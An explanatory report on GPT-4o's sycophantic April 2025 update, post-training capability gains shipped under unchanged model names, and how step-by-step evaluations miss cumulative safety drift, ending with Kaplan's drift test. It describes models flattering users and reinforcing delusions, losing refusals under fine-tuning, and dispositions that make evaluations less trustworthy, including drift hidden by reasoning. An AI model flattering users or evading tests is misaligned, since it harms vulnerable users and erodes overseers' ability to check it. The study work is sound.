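There appears to be no published independent measurement of HH's sycophancy, and so no before-and-after comparison. Researchers had only a few days to test HH and can no longer access it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` from its API on 17 February 2026, and the most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks, but it never provided a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o.

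Some studies have measured other versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose beliefs or pseudoscience. Research assistants recorded how often and how strongly each model flattered the user, reinforced delusions, escalated the conversation or gave harmful advice. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high per turn on these behaviours as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn.

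These tests took place months after the rollback, on whatever version of GPT-4o OpenAI was then serving, so the results are not direct evidence about HH. They suggest, however, that GPT-4o still had a serious problem after OpenAI withdrew the April update. The sample was small, at 56 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI provided the API version to let developers evaluate ChatGPT's model. An outsider who tested GPT-4o through the API in April 2025 might therefore have misjudged how much of this behaviour ChatGPT users were seeing.

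*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date. All of them were sycophantic on average, with only a small, statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024 (p = 0.136). This kind of comparison can miss a version deployed for only a few days.

The evidence that HH was unusually sycophantic consists of users' screenshots, employees' accounts and OpenAI's admission. Together they leave little doubt that the model changed for the worse, but they do not show by how much.

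### OpenAI's promises and its record

OpenAI made a first set of promises on 29 April and a longer set on 2 May. The table compares the main promises with what is publicly known about OpenAI's later conduct.

| Promise | Public record |
|---|---|
| Make sycophancy tests part of the launch process | Results exist for GPT-5, but not in the log entries for later Instant updates |
| Treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as reasons to block a launch | No known case of a blocked same-name update |
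| Communicate proactively about model updates in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not | Mostly kept, with clear exceptions |
| Explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates | Kept for a voice update in June 2025, not for later Instant updates |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | No mention in the model release notes up to August 2026 |
| Give spot checks more weight in launch decisions | Internal, so outsiders cannot check |
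| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | A measure of sycophancy in A/B tests of GPT-5 |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | Several revisions of the text, but no compliance scores in the log |
| Give more weight to long-term user satisfaction | Internal, so outsiders cannot check |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept |
| Explore broader, democratic feedback on default behaviour | Partly kept: public input shaped the September 2025 Model Spec |

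The clearest progress was in testing. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-collection site, gives sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. It also lists a change of −0.69 among free users in early A/B tests of GPT-5, apparently a fall of 69%. The figures seem to come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. If so, OpenAI had added measures of sycophancy to its offline and A/B tests by the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues independently supports the direction of the change but not its size.

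GPT-5 was a major launch, whereas the GPT-4o update that caused the trouble was incremental. OpenAI's model release notes have five entries for updates to existing Instant models between October 2025 and May 2026. None includes a sycophancy score, not even the January 2026 entry for a more conversational default personality. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results.

Outsiders cannot easily check the promise to block launches, because a company that holds back an update need not announce it. The nearest public case is from June 2025, when OpenAI released a new snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI withdrew it after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

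The same case is an exception to OpenAI's promise to communicate, because the company deployed the snapshot without a log entry about a month after making that promise. A second exception is OpenAI's deliberate cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, which it logged 25 days late.

However, OpenAI logged a small change to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images ten days after making the promise, and from October 2025 it logged most same-name updates on the day they began. In late April 2025 it also said it was working on further improvements to GPT-4o, but the notes list none after May, so OpenAI either made no further changes worth logging or made some without logging them. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

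An entry can also fail to show how much a model has changed. Kirgis and colleagues compared their early October 2025 tests of GPT-5's chat model in the API with another benchmark's August results. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant, which concerned users in distress, may explain the reversal, but the log entry included no measure of the update's effect.

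OpenAI has largely not kept its promise about known limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause small drops in audio quality and occasional sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. The five entries for Instant models contain no comparable warning, although changes in a text model's tone had prompted the promise.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures on which HH had done well, though none of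 this shows that OpenAI broke its promise to favour long-term satisfaction.

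## Whether a post-training update is a scaling step

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is remembered for what it did to the model's manner, and a scaling step is an increase in capability. It is therefore not obvious that updates of this kind matter to the strategy of advancing in small, tested steps. The argument that some of them do has three premises:

1. Post-training can raise a model's capability substantially.
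2. Developers release some of these gains under an existing model name.
3. If a developer does not test a gain as a step, nobody makes the decision that steps exist to force, which is whether it is safe to go on.

If all three are true, a developer could test carefully at every launch and still take large steps in between.

### How much post-training adds

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points in mathematics may be a larger or smaller advance than ten more points in general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power *C* and then improves it by a method that uses less compute. If a model without the improvement would need a larger amount, *C′*, to score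 as well, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

One example is a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. Earlier verifiers had learned only from final answers. When researchers trained one on solutions in which people had marked every step, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, using roughly 200 times more pre-training compute had raised accuracy by 20 points. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

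The table lists six of the survey's techniques. Training cost is a share of the original training compute, and running cost is a multiple of the model's running cost without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
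| Asking the model to think "step by step" | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent program that tries several approaches and learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Over 67 in mathematics, about 5 in other science tests | About 10% | Same |
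| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Same |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Several need no new weights. For example, a provider could get better performance from the same network by adding an agent program to the system layer.

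These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they relied on often allowed only a lower bound. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and inflated the gains. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques did especially well. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern. They also suspected diminishing returns when several techniques are used on the same task, so one cannot simply multiply the gains.

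The models in that survey are now several generations old. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies the same measure to reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It fits a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across the model pairs and benchmarks examined, the gain was between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

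Epoch AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of that tenfold gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. The two contributions multiply, so each is a factor of about three. OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose which model they had built each reasoning model from, so the pairings are guesses. About one benchmark in ten showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

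There seems to be no reliable figure for how much post-training contributes in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from 2026, says that existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture post-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they spend on it. Its author guesses that better algorithms and data, across both pre-training and post-training, cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

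Some researchers doubt that post-training adds capability at all. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pre-training sets the ceiling on what a model can do, and that post-training cannot bring out an ability the model never acquired. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a common view that reinforcement learning mainly turns rare successes into reliable ones. The evidence for this view is that a base model often catches up with its post-trained version when both get many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts.

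Even if this view is right, post-training makes a large difference to what people can do with a model. Someone who cannot recognise a correct answer gains little from a model that finds it twice in a hundred attempts. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 32 independent steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish about 72%. A developer that wants to know what a model could do in the world has to count such a change as an increase in capability, wherever the underlying ability came from.

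### Gains released under an existing name

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a stronger model and kept the name. The new version scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 33.4% for the old one, according to PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta*. Developers could also have it operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of that skill, using only screenshots, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. The change was large enough that some users called the new version "Claude 3.6".

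Anthropic announced the upgrade publicly and published benchmark results, so it was not a silent update. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested the new version before release. The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from post-training, so the case is better evidence that large gains are released under existing model names than that post-training produces them.

In May 2025, DeepSeek described R1-0528, a new version of its reasoning model R1, as a "minor version upgrade" and credited the improvement to more compute and better algorithms in post-training. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70% to 87.5%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from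 63.5% to 73.3%.

Some of this improvement came from longer reasoning. R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens (word fragments) on each AIME question, almost twice the 12,000 its predecessor used. Users would still have had a model considerably better at math under the same name, R1.

The release was silent for a few hours. *DeepSeek quietly updates R1 AI model amid anticipation for next-gen tech* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the model had appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without documentation or an announcement. DeepSeek formally announced it later the same day, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025). DeepSeek's published results concern performance, and Abraham and Bucknall found no quantitative safety figures from the company for any model.

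OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o, but its size is harder to measure. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI called an updated version a "smarter model across the board". It had moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and reported gains on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and images. The log entry gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the step was.

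One case from 2026 is hard to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. AISI commented that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

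The difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the same test gives a probability of about 0.21 for that result alone.

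Other tests make it more likely that the improvement was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version released in April was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The comparison is indirect because some benchmarks covered only one of the two versions.

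However, this was not an update to a deployed model. According to Epoch AI, the early version was an internal checkpoint, and Anthropic gave participants in its software security programme the stronger one from the start, on 7 April 2026. The case does show that two checkpoints with the same name can differ enough to mislead the public, because AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one already in use.

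Developers have therefore released large gains under existing model names, but the clearest examples are from 2024 and 2025, and all of them were announced. It is unknown whether developers have released similar gains without announcing them.

### Whether such gains escape a decision

The developer decides whether to proceed, so a scaling step does not require a new model name or an announcement. A developer that tests an update thoroughly in private, and would withhold it if the results were bad, has taken a proper step. Outsiders cannot confirm that it did so, which is a serious but separate problem.

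Updates pose a problem when the developer does not test them. Suppose an update triples a model's effective training compute and the next major launch triples it again. If the developer tests only at launches and the gains multiply fully, the next launch test covers a ninefold increase that the developer may have thought of as threefold. People will also have been using the intermediate version for weeks or months before anyone checks what it can do, which is too late to prevent the harm if that version was dangerous.

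None of the cases above is a known example of this. Outside testers evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and both Anthropic and AISI tested Mythos Preview. R1-0528 comes closest, because DeepSeek published evidence of a large gain but no evidence that it had checked what else the gain made possible. A developer can see from a mathematics score that a model has improved, but not whether it has also become better at planning a cyberattack.

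The way a developer classifies its updates can also create a gap. In May 2025, OpenAI described a review process in which it checked for severe harms when a model was potentially at the frontier. It had said in August 2024 that a GPT-4o update was "not a new frontier-class model", which was very likely true. But a company that uses such a label to decide which tests to run has to judge how much a model has improved before measuring the improvement.

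Davidson and colleagues propose a way to avoid many separate tests. A developer would evaluate a new model with the best tools, prompts and agent programs available, treat the result as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer by introducing protective measures well before the model reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and the threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. If the buffer were worth a fivefold increase in compute, the developer would already have allowed at launch for an update worth a factor of three, and would need a new decision only for a larger one, such as an update worth a factor of ten.

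Even if pre-training sets the ceiling on a model's capabilities and post-training only brings out what is already there, a developer would struggle to cover every later update by looking for that ceiling at launch. The ceiling is hard to find in practice, and *Primitives and Paths* warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can support. The theory also concerns only the weights, whereas a provider can change the system around them. Davidson and colleagues point out that an agent program lets a model run code, store memories and browse the web, which no bare language model can do however long its developer trains it.

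So the third premise holds only for some gains. The decision does not cover an update that takes the model beyond what the developer tested and allowed for, unless the developer tests again. A small update can stay within the buffer the developer allowed, though several in a row may use it up.

### The objection that updates mostly change tone

The most direct objection to the argument is that typical updates do not raise capability, and OpenAI's record supports it. Of the eleven dated changes OpenAI logged between October 2025 and October 2026 for models whose names stayed the same, only two clearly enabled a model to do more: the repair of image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and the parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro. The update to GPT-5.6 Sol may be a third, but its effect on capability is unknown. Most of the others adjusted tone, layout or thinking time.

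OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce answers that people prefer, and its large gain came on a test of which answers people preferred. On many standard language benchmarks, it did no better than the model it was built from. Training on user preferences can greatly change the experience of using a model while leaving its knowledge and reasoning much the same.

Sceptics can add that a company has good reasons to save large improvements for a model with a new name. A better model attracts customers and justifies a higher price, but the company can only advertise the improvement if people can tell the new model from the old one. If so, the biggest steps will usually be the most visible.

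The usual reply is that a change of disposition can make a model more dangerous even if its capability stays constant. The expected harm from a type of behaviour is the number of occasions for it, multiplied by the chance that the model behaves that way and by the average harm when it does. Better capability can increase the harm on each occasion, but disposition changes how often the model behaves badly. If 100,000 people a week tell an assistant they want to stop taking prescribed medicine, and it encourages one in 10,000 of them, it encourages 10 people a week. An update that raised the rate to one in 500 would increase that to 200, and could do so without changing the model's scores in medicine.

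The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a change of this kind. A weaker tendency to refuse would have a similar effect. If a model began answering 10% of requests for help with a weapon instead of 1%, its users would have far more access to information it could already produce. Ordinary benchmarks may miss both kinds of change. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wrote that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

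A model's disposition also affects how far its developers can trust later tests. A test is survivable only if people notice when the model fails. If an update made a model more likely to tell its developers what they hoped to hear, or less likely to admit its mistakes, the next evaluation would be less reliable even if the model had learned nothing new.

Changes in a model's disposition need testing, but that does not make them scaling steps. The argument about a first critical try concerns systems powerful enough that a single failure could be irreversible. A flattering chatbot can contribute to terrible harm in individual lives, but OpenAI could still withdraw its GPT-4o update and study what had gone wrong. Developers might not have that chance if the same fault appeared in a system that ran laboratories or wrote its successor's training code. How much a bad disposition matters therefore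 depends on how capable the system is, and developers lose sight of that if they use one term for changes in disposition and changes in capability.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a middle course for re-testing. A provider would have to update its documentation when measurements showed a change in general behaviour, and record changes to components such as the system prompt in a public log. It would have to run a full new evaluation after a large shift in benchmark scores, a new dangerous capability, or a significant change in how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests. A change in refusals, which is a matter of disposition, would therefore trigger the same evaluation as a change in capability.

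### Which updates count

An update that keeps the model's name should count as a scaling step when it makes the deployed system more capable than the developer tested and allowed for at the last decision. The gain can come from new weights, a new tool or more computing time per response. If the developer tests the update before release, it is its own step; otherwise, it is part of a larger step that continues until the next test.

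By this standard, the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a scaling step, and Anthropic treated it as one except that it kept the model's name. R1-0528 was very probably another, although DeepSeek called it "minor". The GPT-4o update of January 2025 and the parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro may also be scaling steps, but OpenAI's log entries give too little information to judge their size. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was a step within development, but AISI's repeated simulation is too small a sample to measure it.

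Edits to warmth, formatting or teaser phrases do not count as scaling steps, and counting them would make the few updates that matter harder to notice. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o does not clearly count either, and a developer that checked only for gains in capability would also have released it.

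## How small changes add up, and why step-by-step tests can miss the total

A developer that tests every update can still lose track of how much its model has changed if it compares each version only with the previous one. A small decline that passes one test becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the developer never measures the total decline.

### Ten updates that all pass

Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful plans in 5% of test conversations. Its developer approves an update if that rate rises by no more than one percentage point from the current version. The first update raises the rate to 6% and the second raises it to 7%, so both pass. After ten such updates the rate is 15%, three times the original, even though every update passed.

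A fixed baseline, an earlier version against which the developer compares every later one, would help. With the original as the baseline and the same one-point limit, the second update would fail, because 7% is two points above 5%. More accurate measurement would not help, because every update in this example does obey the step-by-step rule.

In practice a developer estimates such rates from a sample of prompts, and small differences take very large samples to detect. If the true rates of two versions are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is roughly

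n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample size needed.

| Comparison | Rates | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| First update with the original | 5% and 6% | About 8,100 |
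| Tenth update with the ninth | 14% and 15% | About 19,000 |
| Third update with the original | 5% and 8% | About 1,100 |
| Tenth update with the original | 5% and 15% | About 140 |

A developer with only 140 prompts would have about a 7% chance of a significant result when comparing the first update with the original, versus 5% if nothing had changed. Comparing each later update with the one before it would be no more informative. But comparing the tenth update with the original on the same 140 prompts would probably reveal the total change.

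Real tests need more prompts than the formula suggests, because test prompts are rarely independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models the same questions in several wordings and found that the overlap between prompts multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, the test would need about 24,000 prompts instead of 8,100. Rare behaviours are also hard to track, and Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

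New proposals still use step-by-step measures. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines drift as the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently, for example by answering instead of passing the case to a person. If each of ten updates changes 2% of requests, the version after the tenth could differ from the original on as many as 20% of requests, or on none if later updates undid earlier ones. Abbas and colleagues also want operators to keep a permanent set of test requests. An operator that stored the original version's results on that set could measure the total drift with almost no extra work.

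### Choosing the baseline

Medical statisticians call this problem "bio-creep". Some drug trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an approved one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of drugs can all pass while becoming steadily less effective.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update passed if tests showed it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

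In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. A rule that compared each proposal with the version in use approved nearly nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. A rule that compared each proposal with the original version approved about one, and sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

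The fixed baseline did badly in another simulation, where the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The final sensitivity was 74.9% with the fixed baseline and 80.1% with the step-by-step rule. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so a model much worse than its recent predecessors still compared well with it.

Feng and colleagues got good results in both simulations by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. Sensitivity ended at 77.8% in the first and 79.9% in the second. But this rule was slower to adopt good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% under the step-by-step rule.

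An AI developer faces the same choice of which earlier version to compare a new model with. Showing that the new model flatters users less than the GPT-4o of April 2025 would prove little if several later versions flattered them even less. The developer would also need to compare it with the version that has flattered users least so far.

An absolute limit works in a similar way, because it stays the same when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that companies building on a model set such limits separately for each type of risk, for instance that at least 95% of the database code it writes must pass its tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they tried the method on only 25 prompts. Even if a model made no mistakes on 25 independent prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 11%.

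A fixed test set also becomes less reliable over time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) warns that published test questions can end up in training data, so later versions may do well because they were trained on them. It recommends using new questions alongside the old ones. Users' requests also change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual statistical protections against bio-creep assume the data come from the same population throughout.

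### Changes that push the same way

In the ten-update example, every update makes the model worse. Real updates may partly cancel out, so the total grows faster the more consistently they move in one direction.

If each of *k* updates moves a rate by *d* points in the same direction, the total change is *kd*. If the updates are independent, have a typical size of *d*, and are equally likely to raise or lower the rate, the typical total change is only *d*√*k*. With one-point changes, ten updates add up to 10 points in the first case and about 3 in the second. Forty updates add up to 40 points and about 6.

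Updates can also combine a small steady change with much larger random variation. Suppose each update raises the rate by 0.2 points on average but varies randomly by about one point either way. No single update would look suspicious. After 25 updates, the steady change would add up to 5 points, as much as the typical total from random variation. After 100, it would add up to 20 points, compared with 10 from random variation.

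The way a company chooses its updates can create such a push. If it makes several random variants of its model each time and always releases the one users like best, the model will keep moving towards whatever users like. One of the changes OpenAI combined in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a reward for user approval. Similar rewards in a series of smaller updates could move a model in the same direction more slowly.

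Experiments on open models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can push consistently against safety training, even when the training data are harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews one experiment in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less likely to refuse harmful requests within five training steps on standard instruction data. In others it reviews, models stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly, so a run of clean results did not mean the next step was safe. The paper works out that if fine-tuning moved a model's weights in directions unrelated to safety, the damage would instead be rare and build up smoothly.

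*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights kept moving further from their starting point in a direction associated with harmful behaviour, and the model's score on an automated safety measure fell from about 5 to below 1.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the closest experiment to a series of updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn and scored its safety after each round, combining refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two precautions: mixing 10% safety examples into the training data, and their own method, which restricts training to avoid the weight changes that matter most for safety.

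| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, each of the first three falls was larger than the last, and any sensible test would have caught them. The SafeAnchor column better illustrates how a step-by-step rule fails. The model lost at most 2.7 points in any round, so a rule allowing three-point falls would have passed all five rounds, even though the total loss was almost 10 points. Results also varied by about a point between training runs, which would have made a single fall hard to tell from chance.

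After each round, SafeAnchor's monitor measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, and it triggers corrective training if the rate falls below 95% of the original model's. This baseline stays fixed across rounds. The monitor does not cover truthfulness or bias, which may be one reason the combined score kept falling.

This experiment used a small model from 2023 and trained it more as a customer might to specialise it than as a provider would to improve it. Providers can include far more safety training in their updates, and they sometimes reverse a bad trend. GPT-5, for example, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. These experiments show that the effects of harmless-looking training can add up to make a model less safe, but they don't show whether a commercial model's updates have made it more or less safe.

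### Changes that interact

Changes can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a harmful request gets an answer only if a safety classifier lets it through and the model doesn't refuse it. Each safeguard misses 10% of such requests, independently of the other, so 1% get an answer. Then one team loosens the classifier to reduce false alarms, and another trains the model to refuse less often, so each safeguard now misses 30%. Either change alone would raise the share of harmful requests that get an answer to 3%, an increase of two percentage points, but together they raise it to 9%, an increase of eight points rather than four.

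If each team tested its change on the old system and the company then released both changes together, nobody would have measured the 9%. The company could avoid this by releasing the changes one at a time, so that the second test includes the first change, or by testing the finished system. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, but the company has to test only the combination it releases.

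Testing a release is difficult because people use it with different tools, system prompts and amounts of reasoning, and a model can pass in one configuration and fail in another.

### Kaplan's test for drift

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, measured an interaction of this kind in October 2026. He wanted a test of known precision for drift in a model's dispositions. He compares the test to checking a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading each time for the same object and the correct reading for a known weight.

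He used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. Each answered three batteries of questions:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- **Oversight acceptance:** whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it (30 questions, each in six wordings).
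- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 questions from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark).

A third model classified the replies. The main measure was the share that were aligned, such as those that turned down the extra resources.

Kaplan began with a null test, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. He did this for 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

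The null test also helped show how small a change the instrument could detect. For Qwen with reasoning on, the smallest change in self-interest it could reliably detect was about 3 points. For Qwen with reasoning off, and for Llama, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. For the harmful-request battery, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability and little from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

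Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions to produce drift of known strength. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, with the rest correct, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
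|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew, although the change at 25% was within the margin of error. Qwen's medical advice followed the same pattern. After training on 75% harmful answers, it gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

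Kaplan also measured Qwen's internal activity along a direction associated with seeking power. At 75% harmful data, this measure had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, which agrees with the answers Qwen gave without reasoning. But the measure is hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the later training on harmful answers did, without making the model's answers worse.

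Two changes can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In the copy trained on correct advice, switching reasoning off reduced the share of aligned answers by about 9 percentage points. Making 75% of the training answers harmful reduced it by about 1 point when reasoning stayed on. Together, the two changes reduced it by about 39 points. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have approved the copy trained on 75% harmful answers, even if it compared that copy with a fixed baseline.

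Providers change how long their models reason, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 in early 2026. A modest cut might not expose much of the drift, but deployments that switch reasoning off would. When Kaplan limited Qwen's reasoning to 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph or two, the 75% copy drifted by about 5 points, compared with 21 points with no reasoning.

It is not clear why reasoning hides the drift. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so as far as Kaplan could tell, Qwen was not deliberately concealing bad intentions. One possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mostly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to influence the answer again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text also seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan was less certain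 of this result.

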